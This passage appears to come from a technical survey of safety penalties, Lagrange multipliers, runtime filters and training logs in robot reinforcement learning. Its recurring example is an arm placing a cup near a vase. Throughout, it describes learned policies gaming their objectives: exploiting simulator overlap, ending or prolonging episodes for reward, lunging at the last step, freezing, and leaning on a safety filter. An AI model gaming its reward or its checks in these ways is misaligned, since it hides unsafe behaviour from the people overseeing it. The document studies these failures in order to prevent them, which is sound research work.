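Suppose the vase breaks if the contact force exceeds 20 newtons, and the penalty is the average force over a rollout of 100 steps. A 5-newton push lasting 20 steps and a 100-newton blow lasting one step both give a penalty of 1 newton, but only the blow breaks the vase.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, also criticise limits on expected cost for treating rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. They propose measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. This helps identify prolonged violations, but it would not protect the vase. If each step of contact counts as one unsafe step, the light push scores 20 and the blow scores 1.

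Averaging over rollouts can hide severe cases too. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* measured this on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. On one task, policies trained with constrained policy optimisation had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but their worst ten episodes averaged 139, more than five times the budget. The other algorithms exceeded the budget even on average, and their worst episodes had costs between 4 and 18 times the budget.

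Some penalties also level off as the force rises. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, train a simulated Panda arm to press a button on a box. At every step, the arm loses

0.2 × tanh(F/20)

where F is the largest force from a collision with any part of the box except the button. The tanh function approaches 1 for large inputs, so no single step can cost more than 0.2. With F in newtons, a touch of 5 newtons costs 0.049 per step. Five steps of light touching therefore cost 0.245, more than a one-step blow of any strength. That is a property of the formula, and not something the arm was seen to exploit.

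### Soft simulators and learned cost models

In simulation, solid objects can overlap. Suppose a simulator calculates contact force from the depth of the overlap, at 1 newton per millimetre. If a gripper pushes 5 millimetres into the vase, the simulator records only 5 newtons, well under the 20-newton limit. A real ceramic vase would not give way by 5 millimetres, so the same motion would tip it over or crack it.

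*Factory* (2022), a paper on simulating robotic assembly, reports that simulation developers commonly find reinforcement learning exploiting any inaccuracy that raises the reward. In a competition to control a simulated person with a prosthetic leg, one team noticed that its agent sometimes crossed its legs, because the simulator let one leg pass through the other (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, 2019).

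Tang and colleagues tackled overlap between the peg and the material around the hole in a simulated insertion task. After each episode, a program measures how deeply any of 1,000 points on and inside the peg entered that material. If the overlap is more than 1 millimetre, training ignores the episode's reward. Otherwise, it scales the reward down as the overlap increases. With both rules, the policy inserted the peg in 84.9 to 87.6 per cent of trials, depending on how much overlap still counted as a success. With only one rule or neither, success stayed below 40 per cent.

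The untreated policy had a low success rate even when every insertion counted, however deeply the peg overlapped solid material, so pushing through the material had not made it successful.

A learned cost model, a network trained to recognise unsafe behaviour, can miss some cases. If its training examples show only the gripper knocking the vase over, it may give a low cost to a collision with the elbow. Training then favours paths where the elbow hits the vase. The documented cases mostly concern learned rewards. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model used images to predict whether a robot had assembled a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task because the model repeatedly predicted success too early. A cost model that repeatedly misses collisions could mislead training in the same way.

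### Why ending or prolonging a rollout can pay

Once a rollout ends, the policy receives no more rewards or penalties, which is equivalent to a reward of zero at every later step. Ending early therefore increases the policy's return if the rewards and penalties from continuing would add up to less than zero.

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.1 to encourage speed. Placing the cup carefully takes 100 steps and earns 5, for a total of 5 − 10 = −5. If the rollout also ends when the arm leaves its workspace, and the arm can do that in 10 steps, then leaving scores −1, and the policy learns to leave. If knocking over the vase also ends the rollout, at a penalty of 3, doing so at step 10 scores −4, which is still better than placing the cup. A vase penalty above 4 would make knocking over the vase worse than placing the cup, but leaving the workspace would still be the best option.

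A bonus on every step instead rewards the arm for delaying the task. If the arm earns 0.1 per step for keeping clear of the vase, placing the cup at step 100 earns 10 from the bonus and 5 for the task, or 15 in total. Holding the cup in the air until the 300-step limit earns 30.

A designer can introduce this bias without choosing any step penalty or bonus. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action in a given state came from the demonstrator rather than the policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for actions that look like the demonstrator's. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that common reward formulas favour longer or shorter episodes regardless of what the demonstrator did.

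| Reward per step | Sign | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | Prolongs the episode |
| log D | Never positive | Ends the episode early |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either, but mostly negative early in training | Ends the episode early at first |

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first bias with a two-move task, adapted here to the cup. The demonstrator carries the cup to the shelf and puts it down. A looping policy carries it to the shelf, takes it away, carries it back and only then puts it down.

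Carrying makes up half of the moves in both cases, so the discriminator gives it D = 1/2. Putting the cup down is half of the demonstrator's moves but a quarter of the policy's, so D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. The demonstrator never takes the cup away, so D = 0 for that move. With natural logarithms, the rewards −log(1 − D) are 0.69 for carrying, 1.10 for putting down and 0 for taking away. At a discount factor of 0.99, the two totals are

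demonstrator: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

looping policy: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The loop scores higher even though the discriminator correctly identifies the wrong move. The direct route would score higher only if the reward for carrying were less than about 2 per cent of the reward for putting the cup down, and here it is 63 per cent.

Kostrikov and colleagues found the problem on a simulated Kuka arm that had to reach a block quickly or push one block next to another. With the reward −log(1 − D), the arm completely failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations. The same bias helped on a simulated one-legged robot that has to keep hopping. With an untrained discriminator that returned D = 0.5 for everything, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score because it earned a constant reward for not falling over.

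Their remedy adds an extra state that the policy enters when the episode ends, and lets the discriminator learn a reward for being there. If the demonstrator finishes quickly, finishing earns the policy a reward too. With this change, the Kuka arm learned both tasks. A practical drawback, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes, is that developers have to modify each environment to add the extra states.

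*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turns the problem into two quick tests. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or end the episode by moving to a third. Every step earns +1 in the first test and −1 in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first test but did worse than random in the second, which means they prolonged episodes regardless of the reward. A third implementation succeeded in the second test and failed in the first. Someone who ran only one test could mistake a built-in bias for successful imitation.

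Subtracting a safety penalty from any of these rewards makes each remaining step worth less, which adds to the incentive to end the episode early. A faulty success detector can also make stopping easier. Luo and colleagues studied a training method that penalises every step and ends the episode when a learned reward model reports success. In their drawer task, the detector reported success in 89 per cent of the rollouts where the robot had opened the wrong drawer and in 73 per cent of the real successes.

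### The robot that lunged at its target

Rudin and colleagues gave their four-legged robot 6 seconds to reach a target. The task reward depended on the robot's distance from the target in a short window at the end, while penalties for collisions, motor torque and rough movement applied throughout. They found that if the window is too short, the robot learns to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The simulation ends before the fall incurs a penalty, but a real robot would crash.

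The team made the window 1 second long, so that the robot had to stop at the target and stay upright. Without such a window, an arm placing a cup on a shelf could throw it just before time runs out, so that the cup is in the right place on the last step and breaks afterwards.

Discounting caused a second timing problem. Walking brings penalties, and later penalties count for less, so the robot learned to stand still and then sprint. For the arm, suppose each step of movement brings a penalty of 1, and the arm needs to move for 50 steps in a rollout of 300. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted penalty is 39.5 if it moves at the start and 3.2 if it moves at the end. If the task reward arrives only at the end, waiting doesn't reduce it. The arm would then rush past the vase, which could be much more dangerous than moving slowly from the start. To counter the delay, Rudin and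 colleagues added a penalty that applies when the robot's speed is below 0.1 metres per second and it is more than half a metre from the target.

### Freezing under a heavy penalty

Very large penalties can stop a robot from doing its task at all. An arm that never moves incurs no penalty, but this is still specification gaming if the designer wanted the arm to put a cup on a shelf.

Braun and colleagues tested this with their button-pressing arm by greatly increasing the collision penalty. Policies trained with an existing method then avoided both the box and the button, and their returns were close to zero. Even with the normal penalty, a method that explored by adding noise to the policy's parameters hit the box so often that its final policies tended not to press anything.

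Freezing was at least partly a failure to find a policy that scored better on the same objective. Braun and colleagues' own method first searches for complete movements that press the button, then uses them as examples when it trains the policies. Under the same heavy penalty, all the policies trained this way pressed the button and earned much higher returns than the frozen ones.

Suppose that early in training the arm places the cup in 10 per cent of attempts, for a reward of 10, and hits the vase in 50 per cent, for a penalty of λ. An attempt then scores 1 − 0.5λ on average, so staying still, which scores 0, is better once λ is above 2. A skilled policy that succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts and hits the vase in 1 per cent would score 9 − 0.01λ, which is positive for any λ below 900. When λ is between 2 and 900, staying still scores lower than the skilled policy but higher than the early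 attempts, so training may never reach the skilled policy. Above 900, staying still scores higher than the skilled policy too.

### Are these ordinary bugs?

Someone could object that these failures don't reveal a deep problem with safety penalties, because the programmer checked too few points or handled the end of the episode badly, and better engineering removes the fault. Past fixes strongly support this objection. Kostrikov and colleagues' arm learned its tasks, and Rudin and colleagues' robot climbed stairs and jumped gaps outside the simulator. Guthrie stopped the car from driving through walls by checking a shape that encloses everywhere the car could be between two steps.

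But each fix is another measurement, which can have gaps of its own. Guthrie's enclosing shape closes the time gap, but its guarantee assumes that the car moves exactly as the model predicts. Tang and colleagues' overlap check relies on 1,000 sampled points, so a very thin overlap could fall between them. The team whose agent crossed its legs added a penalty calculated from the positions of the head, pelvis and two feet, but the shins could overlap while those four positions looked normal. A robot that wandered at 0.11 metres per second would avoid the penalty for standing still, although it would incur the other penalties for walking.

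These remaining gaps may not matter much in practice, because a gap leads to gaming only if the policy can learn to exploit it for a higher score, and some fixes leave little to gain. But the designer has to know about a gap before fixing it, and in several of these cases someone noticed the gap only because the robot behaved strangely. A policy that brushes the vase with its elbow but otherwise works normally is easier to miss.

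A fix can also hide a different violation. Luo and colleagues fixed their drawer reward by redrawing the camera images so that every object the instruction did not name appeared in its original place. The robot then got no credit for moving the wrong drawer, and on the real arm the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8 per cent rather than 24.2 per cent. In the cup task, the instruction would name the cup and the shelf but not the vase, so the same fix would redraw a toppled vase as upright before the model scored the rollout.

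## Replacing the fixed weight with a stated limit

A penalty weight of 2 on touching the vase sets how much each touch reduces the reward, but it doesn't limit how often the arm touches the vase, so the designer learns the touch rate only after training. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a non-negotiable requirement should instead enter training as a limit, such as "at most one touch in a hundred rollouts", and that the algorithm should search for a weight that meets it.

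Two of their reasons concern the weight itself. Sometimes no weight gives the right answer, as in their cosine example, and finding a usable one takes repeated training runs. They measured the second problem on a small image classifier that was meant to keep at most half of its connections. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5 per cent of the connections active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3 per cent. After five more runs between those values, they reached a weight of 0.221, which left 50.5 per cent active, close enough to the target to stop.

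Their third reason is that a stated limit makes developers more accountable. With a weighted sum, a developer can relax a safety requirement by lowering λ from 2 to 1, which looks like ordinary tuning. With a stated limit, the developer would have to raise the permitted touch rate, say from 1 to 5 per cent, which is visibly a change in what the robot may do. The limit therefore records the designer's intention, and no such record existed in the earlier case of two designers with identical code.

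### Adjusting the weight during training

The usual method keeps the weighted sum but lets the weight change. At regular intervals the program measures the cost and applies

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − limit))

The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero. A weight that changes in this way is a Lagrange multiplier. The dual step size, η, sets how quickly the weight changes. The policy update is the same as with a fixed weight, and setting η to zero keeps the weight fixed.

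In the earlier gripper example, the demonstrator moved at 1.5 decimetres per second and the limit is 1. The objective is now ½(v − 1.5)² + λ(v − 1), which is smallest at v = 1.5 − λ. Suppose η is 0.5 and training fully adapts the speed after each change in the weight λ.

| Update | λ | Speed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
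| 3 | 0.4375 | 1.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.4995 | 1.0005 | 0.0005 |

The excess halves with every update, and λ approaches 0.5. If the demonstrator had moved at 3 decimetres per second, the same procedure with the same η would have taken λ to 2 and the speed to 1, again without anyone having to know the weight in advance.

Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed and adjusted weights on a small classification task with 400 points in two equal classes. A linear classifier had to separate the classes while giving the first one an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent. This requirement conflicts with accuracy, because only half the points belong to that class. They tried 20 values from 0 to 100 as fixed weights, then the same values as dual step sizes.

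No fixed weight came within a percentage point of the 70 per cent target. The 14 smallest gave an average probability of 54 per cent or less, and the six largest gave 75 per cent or more. With an adjusted weight, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target. One of the five failures was a step size of zero, which cannot change the weight, and the other four were too small to reach the target in 10,000 training steps. Accuracy at the target was 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the closest fixed weight, which gave an average probability of 75 per cent.

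In the successful runs the multiplier settled at about 1.83, between two of the fixed weights on the grid, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between them might well find a fixed weight that works. But a fixed weight would have to be close to one particular value, whereas any step size on the grid from about 0.002 to 100 was good enough. Adjusting the weight made each run about 5 per cent slower on this task and under 2 per cent slower on the image classifier.

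The task was also easy, since every update used the whole dataset and the cost measurement had no noise. On Cao and Borrelli's simulated race car, versions that adjusted λ did about as well as one with a fixed weight.

### Oscillation and damping

A neural network changes only a little with each gradient step, so it does not fully adapt before λ changes again. Suppose the gripper's speed takes a single gradient step of size 0.1 after each change in λ, with η still at 0.5. The gripper is too fast for the first seven updates, so λ keeps rising. By the time the speed drops below the limit, λ is 1.22, more than twice what it should be. The speed keeps falling to 0.76 as λ comes down, and later rises above the limit again.

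| Update | λ, plain updates | Speed, plain updates | Speed with damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 1.22 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 22 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.38 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the multiplier term. The effective weight is λ + κ(v − 1), or zero if that is negative, with κ = 4 here. The added part is large when the gripper is far too fast and falls to zero at the limit, so λ does not have to rise as high. Unlike an ordinary squared penalty, this method does not leave the speed permanently above the limit, because λ supplies the weight needed there.

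Under plain updates, the oscillation in this example eventually dies out because the imitation loss curves upwards and pulls the speed towards a single value. In Ramirez and colleagues' cosine example, the loss curves the other way, and plain updates either circled the right answer or got stuck at one end of the range. They added damping with a proportional-integral controller, which reacts to both the current and the accumulated past excess and is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian. With damping, training reached the right answer at every limit they tried. The damping strength is another setting to tune, which they name as an obstacle to wider use.

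In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) set the strength of the extra correction from the slope of the constraint. Suppose the touch rate is 10 percentage points over its limit. If moving the arm's path by a centimetre changes the rate by 10 points, the path has to move 1 centimetre, but if it changes the rate by 2 points, the path has to move 5. Dividing the excess by the slope estimates the distance back to the limit. Their method adds a term based on this distance only while the policy is over the limit. They prove that the term doesn't change the solutions to the constrained problem's first-order optimality conditions. On simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, they report faster recovery from violations than with earlier multiplier and penalty methods.

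### The case for penalties

Ramirez and colleagues do not want to turn every quantity into a limit. For the cup task, there is no obvious threshold at which the arm's motion becomes too jerky, so a small weight on jerk makes sense. A limit suits the vase better if the owner wants it left alone. They also acknowledge that a penalty is simple to add to existing training code and often gives acceptable results after moderate tuning, but they argue that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement.

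They also concede that constrained training can be hard, since the cost estimates are noisy and the updates may oscillate or diverge, and that a policy that meets its limit on the training layouts may exceed it on new ones. They reply that penalties have both problems too, because a weighted sum is just as noisy and generalises no better.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) argues more directly for penalties. The usual cost signal is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so a robot has to collide many times before it can learn to predict where collisions happen. The paper also argues that limits restrict exploration, and that a badly chosen limit makes a policy either too permissive or too cautious.

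The alternative starts from rules such as "if an obstacle is close in front, do not drive forward". When the robot enters a state that a rule covers, a program samples similar states, which the robot does not have to visit, and runs the policy network on each. If the network's output is to drive forward in 80 of 100 sampled states, training subtracts 0.8 from the reward. With 100 samples, the estimate differed from an exact verification tool's result by less than 1 per cent, and took about a twentieth of a second instead of more than two and a half minutes.

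The team trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach goals among obstacles it could drive through, so shortcuts through them brought more reward. They then tested the policies in a larger arena with unfamiliar obstacles.

| Training objective | Goals reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Reward minus a collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| Reward minus the rule-based penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |
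| Limit on collision cost, with a multiplier | 2.5 | 18.2 |

Policies trained with the rule-based penalty reached three times as many goals as those trained with the constrained method, at about the same collision cost. But the constrained method received only the collision signal, without the extra information in the rules, so the two methods differed in both the signal and how training used it. Policies trained with the collision penalty, which used the same signal as the constrained method, reached more goals but had about 40 per cent more collision cost. These results are a good reason to give training a more informative cost. They don't show that a weight is better than a limit, because Marchesini and colleagues did not try a limit on the rule-based measure.

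Their method also requires someone to write the rules. That is feasible for a robot with 11 distance readings, but the team leaves camera images to future work.

### What a stated limit still permits

A limit stops the policy from committing extra violations to improve task performance, but only if those violations are measured. In the earlier example with contact sensors only in the fingertips, a policy with a limit of zero touches would still choose the elbow path, because that path has a measured touch rate of zero and gives more reward than the wide path.

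A limit on expected cost still allows a few severe rollouts if most are clean. Suppose the cost is the amount by which peak contact force exceeds 20 newtons, with an average budget of 1 newton per rollout. A policy that hits the vase with 120 newtons once in a hundred rollouts uses exactly that budget. Setting the cost to 1 whenever the force exceeds 20 newtons, with a budget of 0.001, would rule this policy out. But a 21-newton hit would then have the same cost as a 120-newton one, so a designer who cares about both frequency and severity needs two limits.

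### Constrained fine-tuning of vision-language-action models

SafeVLA (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a multiplier when fine-tuning a VLA. Tayal and Nambi describe it as a Lagrangian version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each policy update small. The policy trains in simulation, where the program adds up the safety costs in each rollout. It raises the multiplier when the average is over the limit and lowers it when the average is under.

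In Tayal and Nambi's tests on simulated household navigation, SafeVLA had an average cost per episode of 1.82, compared with 13.2 for a VLA fine-tuned without a safety mechanism. When the robot also had to fetch an object, SafeVLA reduced the cost less, from 14.1 to 8.98. It also raised the success rate from 0.45 to 0.59 in navigation and from 0.15 to 0.34 in fetching. An episode counted as a success only if it contained no violation, so some of the increase reflects fewer violations.

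*SafeDojo* (2026) tests SafeVLA on a simulated Franka arm that moves household objects with an obstacle close to the target. All the methods started from the same policy, trained on collision-free demonstrations.

| Method | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on reward alone | 54.1% | 39.9% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% |
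| *SafeDojo* | 64.5% | 53.3% |

SafeVLA completed about as many tasks as a policy trained on reward alone and had fewer collisions. Still, roughly one in six of its completed tasks involved a collision.

*SafeDojo* also uses a multiplier, but trains the policy on imagined rollouts from a video model, which avoids real collisions during training. A small network predicts the probability of contact at each step. The cost of a rollout is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, with a limit of 0.2. The selected policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit. Yet in a test on a single task with the same training settings, the arm completed 74 per cent of episodes but only 58 per cent without a collision, so at least 16 per cent of episodes included one. *SafeDojo* notes that meeting the limit on predicted cost does not establish that the robot meets the real constraint.

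The multiplier's starting value also mattered in that test. Starting values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 gave collision-free success rates of 38, 58 and 26 per cent, respectively. This is probably because training was short, with only 20 to 100 policy updates. With a dual step size of 0.05 and a limit of 0.2, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so it needs at least 40 updates to get from 0.6 to 0.2. A multiplier that changes slowly in a short run behaves much like a fixed weight, and someone still has to choose its starting value.

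On a real Franka robot, *SafeDojo* completed 76 per cent of trials across five tasks, and it completed 70 per cent of all trials without a collision. The number of trials was small.

### Separating the task from recovery

Tayal and Nambi object that a multiplier applies the same penalty in every state. When the average cost is too high, λ rises and makes the policy more cautious even in states where nothing is at risk. Their method, ShieldVLA (September 2026), decides state by state whether to train for the task or for safety.

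It needs a safety margin ℓ, a number that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the cup, this could be the distance to the vase minus a centimetre. A network called the safety critic then estimates the worst margin ahead if the robot behaves as safely as it can from now on:

V(s) = max over policies of min over t of γᵗ ℓ(sₜ)

An arm 6 centimetres from the vase has a positive margin at that moment, but if it is moving too fast to stop in time, every possible continuation hits the vase, so V is negative. Because V is based on the minimum over time, many safe steps cannot offset one bad one, as they can with expected cost.

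During training, the critic rates the policy's proposed action in each state. If the rating is above a threshold δ, the update uses only the task reward. Otherwise, the update leaves out the task reward and changes the action in the direction that raises the critic's rating. A multiplier still adjusts the strength of these safety updates, but it has no effect in states where the rating is above δ. The trained policy runs without the critic.

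Since nobody labels every camera image for safety, a vision-language model scores each training image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. A program then calibrates these scores using one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

In the arm experiment, a simulated Franka has to reach a target on a table without touching an upright cylinder.

| Method | Success | Average cost per episode |
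|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 0.10 | 45.0 |
| SafeVLA | 0.34 | 13.4 |
| ShieldVLA | 0.45 | 3.5 |

Each figure covers 200 episodes, and success again requires zero violations. Repeating the ShieldVLA training with three random seeds gave standard deviations of 0.03 for success and 0.74 for cost, so the improvement over SafeVLA is unlikely to be due to chance. But the arm still failed or broke a limit in more than half the episodes.

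To see what the gate contributes, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic but replaced the gate with an ordinary weighted penalty on low ratings, and tested this only on a simulated wheeled robot. The success rate was 0.33 with the weighted penalty, 0.54 with the gate and 0.34 for SafeVLA. The corresponding costs were 7.8, 6.9 and 14.6. Most of the reduction in cost therefore came with the new critic and its image scores, while the gate mainly improved success.

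A second comparison replaced the graded image scores with a plain signal for collision or no collision. On the Franka arm, this reduced cost further, from 3.5 to 1.2, but success fell from 0.45 to 0.25. Without graded warnings before a collision, the gate switched to recovery too early and kept the arm away from useful states. Results on the household tasks were mixed. In fetching, the plain signal had the higher success rate, 0.60 against 0.49. Where a collision could break a fragile vase, a designer might reasonably choose the version with the lower cost, even though it completes fewer tasks.

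The threshold δ brings back some of the tuning that a stated limit was meant to avoid. On a simulated car, raising δ from 0 to 0.15 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.08 and barely changed success, but success started to drop at 0.2. Where unsafe events are rare, the critic has too few examples to learn the boundary, and Tayal and Nambi say that δ then becomes a hand-tuned setting.

The gate also depends heavily on the critic being right. If the critic wrongly rates a state as safe, training applies no safety pressure there, whereas a penalty on measured collisions would still apply some. The method offers no formal guarantee, and all its tests were in simulation.

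### When the limits conflict

The multiplier λ cannot settle if no policy can meet the limit, because the cost stays too high and each update raises λ again. If two limits conflict, both multipliers can keep growing, and the balance between them depends on the details of the algorithm.

Andrews and colleagues study such a conflict in imitation learning, using a simulated car and a pedestrian who may suddenly appear on a crossing. One constraint limits total acceleration, including braking, to 2.5. The other requires the car to brake hard enough to stop in time. Stopping from speed v within a free distance d takes a deceleration of at least v²/(2d). At a speed of 1.8 and a distance of 0.5, the car needs 3.24, so it cannot satisfy both constraints.

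Earlier theory shows that when a convex problem has no solution that meets every constraint, the augmented Lagrangian with equal penalty strengths converges to the solution with the smallest total violation, so it compromises on both the pedestrian constraint and the acceleration limit. Andrews and colleagues instead keep the penalty strength for the pedestrian constraint fixed and shrink the one for the acceleration limit. They prove that training then meets the pedestrian constraint exactly, violates the acceleration limit as little as possible, and imitates the expert as well as it can within those two conditions. The proof requires convex constraints on the policy's outputs and assumes that the pedestrian constraint can be met on its own. It also treats the set of possible policies as convex, which does not hold for a neural network of fixed size.

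They trained on 1,000 demonstrations from a simulated expert that did not always brake hard enough, then ran each learned policy 2,000 times.

| Policy | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both constraints with equal priority | 14% |
| Pedestrian constraint first | 0% |

With only the acceleration limit, the car hit the pedestrian far more often than the expert did, because obeying the limit prevented emergency braking. A stated limit can make a policy more dangerous if it conflicts with a more important one. When the two constraints had equal priority, the car violated both less than the expert did but fully satisfied neither.

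A ranking also settles the case where the arm has five seconds to place the cup but needs six to go around the vase. If avoiding the vase ranks above the time limit, the arm goes around it and takes six seconds. The designer has to choose the order, but not how many seconds a broken vase is worth.

### Projections and runtime filters

Some limits are simple enough to build into the policy. If the gripper may not exceed 1 decimetre per second, the program can reduce any higher command to that speed. This is a projection, which replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing a constraint directly when its structure allows, because the constraint then holds throughout training and needs no weight.

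Keeping away from a vase is harder, because whether an action is safe depends on where the vase is and what the arm does next. A runtime filter calculates this while the robot works. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, add such a filter, called AEGIS, to an existing VLA without retraining it. At each step it solves

minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where u_VLA is the action the VLA proposes, u is the action the robot carries out, and h is the distance between the gripper and the obstacle. The constraint slows the approach as the distance shrinks. With α(h) = 2h, for example, the gripper may approach at up to 20 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres away, but at no more than 2 centimetres per second from 1 centimetre away. If the proposed action already satisfies this, the filter leaves it unchanged.

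Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system identifies the obstacle correctly and completely encloses both the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the arm, so an elbow could still knock over the vase. A vision-language model picks out only the most critical obstacle. Before fitting the ellipsoid, the program removes errors by discarding the 20 per cent of measured points furthest from the obstacle's centre. This might cut off the top of a tall vase.

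The filter's effectiveness seems to depend on the policy it is applied to. Hu and colleagues report that it raised obstacle avoidance by more than 50 per cent and task success by nearly 10 per cent with the VLA π0.5. In *SafeDojo*'s comparison, adding it to a different VLA reduced task completion from 52.1 to 32.4 per cent and collision-free completion from 39.0 to 28.5 per cent. That VLA had never been trained with its actions being changed, so a correction could leave the arm in an unfamiliar position from which the VLA could not continue the task.

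### What a policy learns behind a filter

An obvious remedy is to switch the filter on during training. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested this on a drone that had to fly a figure of eight. They set the position limits 5 per cent smaller than the figure itself, so perfect tracking would break them. Their filter plans 20 steps ahead and makes the smallest change that keeps the drone within its limits. Training also subtracts

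α × ‖proposed action − corrected action‖²

from the reward and starts each episode in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. (This α is a penalty weight and has nothing to do with the function α(h) in AEGIS.)

In simulation, a drone trained without the filter broke its limits in 82.8 per cent of training steps. Penalising violations reduced this to 67 per cent at best, while the filter reduced it to about 0.2 per cent. Some violations remained because the team had softened the limits slightly so that the filter could always find an answer. Training steps took about five times as long with the filter in these simulations, though the drone needed fewer of them. On a real drone, the policies trained with the filter also tracked the figure better than one trained with neither the filter nor a penalty, scoring up to 316 out of 375 compared with 264.

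The team then removed the filter from the simulated drones after training. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

At α = 1, the setting with the best return, the policy could hardly fly without the filter. During training it had received the reward for the corrected action, so an unsafe command could score well if the filter turned it into a good one. The penalty for needing a correction was too small to discourage this. An arm trained in the same way might push straight towards the vase and rely on the filter to steer it around, so it could hit the vase if the camera lost sight of it.

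This dependence does no harm if the filter stays on, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume. Raising α to 10 removed most of the dependence and lowered the filtered return by less than 2 per cent, but every policy they tested still broke the limits when it flew without the filter.

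## Signs of a traded penalty in the training run

The total loss can fall steadily while a policy becomes less safe. Suppose an arm learns the cup task by imitation, with a penalty weight of 0.5 on contact with the vase. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Epoch | Imitation loss | Penalty | Penalty × 0.5 | Total loss | Touch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 2% |
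| 20 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 5% |
| 30 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 9% |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 14% |

Between epochs 10 and 40, the imitation loss falls by 0.58 and the weighted penalty rises by only 0.20, so the total loss falls. Someone who plots only the total loss would think the run is going well, even though the arm touches the vase seven times as often at epoch 40 as at epoch 10.

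### What to log

The training program already computes each term before adding them together, so logging them separately takes little extra compute. It should log the penalty without its weight λ, because weighted curves are hard to compare between runs that use different weights. A weighted penalty of 0.25 could be a large violation at λ = 0.5 or a small one at λ = 5.

An average penalty also combines frequent light touches with rare hard ones, so the log should include the frequency, typical size and maximum of violations. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training for a simulated car that drives to goals past hazards. Without a cost limit, the mean cost per episode was 19.9. With a limit and a Lagrange multiplier, the mean was 13.7, but the 99th percentile was 83, compared with 68 without the limit. A high percentile is easier to compare between runs than a maximum, which tends to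 grow with the number of rollouts.

Splitting the log by task phase can reveal violations that have moved from one phase to another. If touches per hundred rollouts fall from 10 to 4 during the approach but rise from 1 to 7 while the arm withdraws after releasing the cup, the total stays at 11. Phase also matters when interpreting contact force, since 8 newtons may be normal when the cup meets the shelf but may indicate a collision on the way there.

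Different kinds of failure need separate curves too. In Luo and colleagues' trials on a real arm, training on the learned visual reward raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points but also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 16.

A rising touch rate can be a false alarm early in training. An arm that never gets near the vase can't touch it, so touches may rise only because the arm has learned to reach the shelf. Dividing touches by the number of rollouts that pass the vase corrects for this. The log can also miss violations, since it doesn't include contact that no sensor registers.

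### Nominal and effective weight

The number λ in the training settings is the nominal weight. The effective weight is how strongly the penalty acts on the policy compared with the task. For plain gradient descent, one can measure it as

effective weight = λ × ‖gradient of penalty‖ / ‖gradient of task loss‖

Suppose λ and the size of the penalty gradient both stay at 1 throughout training. If the task gradient shrinks from 4 to 0.5 as the arm learns to copy the demonstrations, the penalty's effective weight rises from 0.25 to 2.

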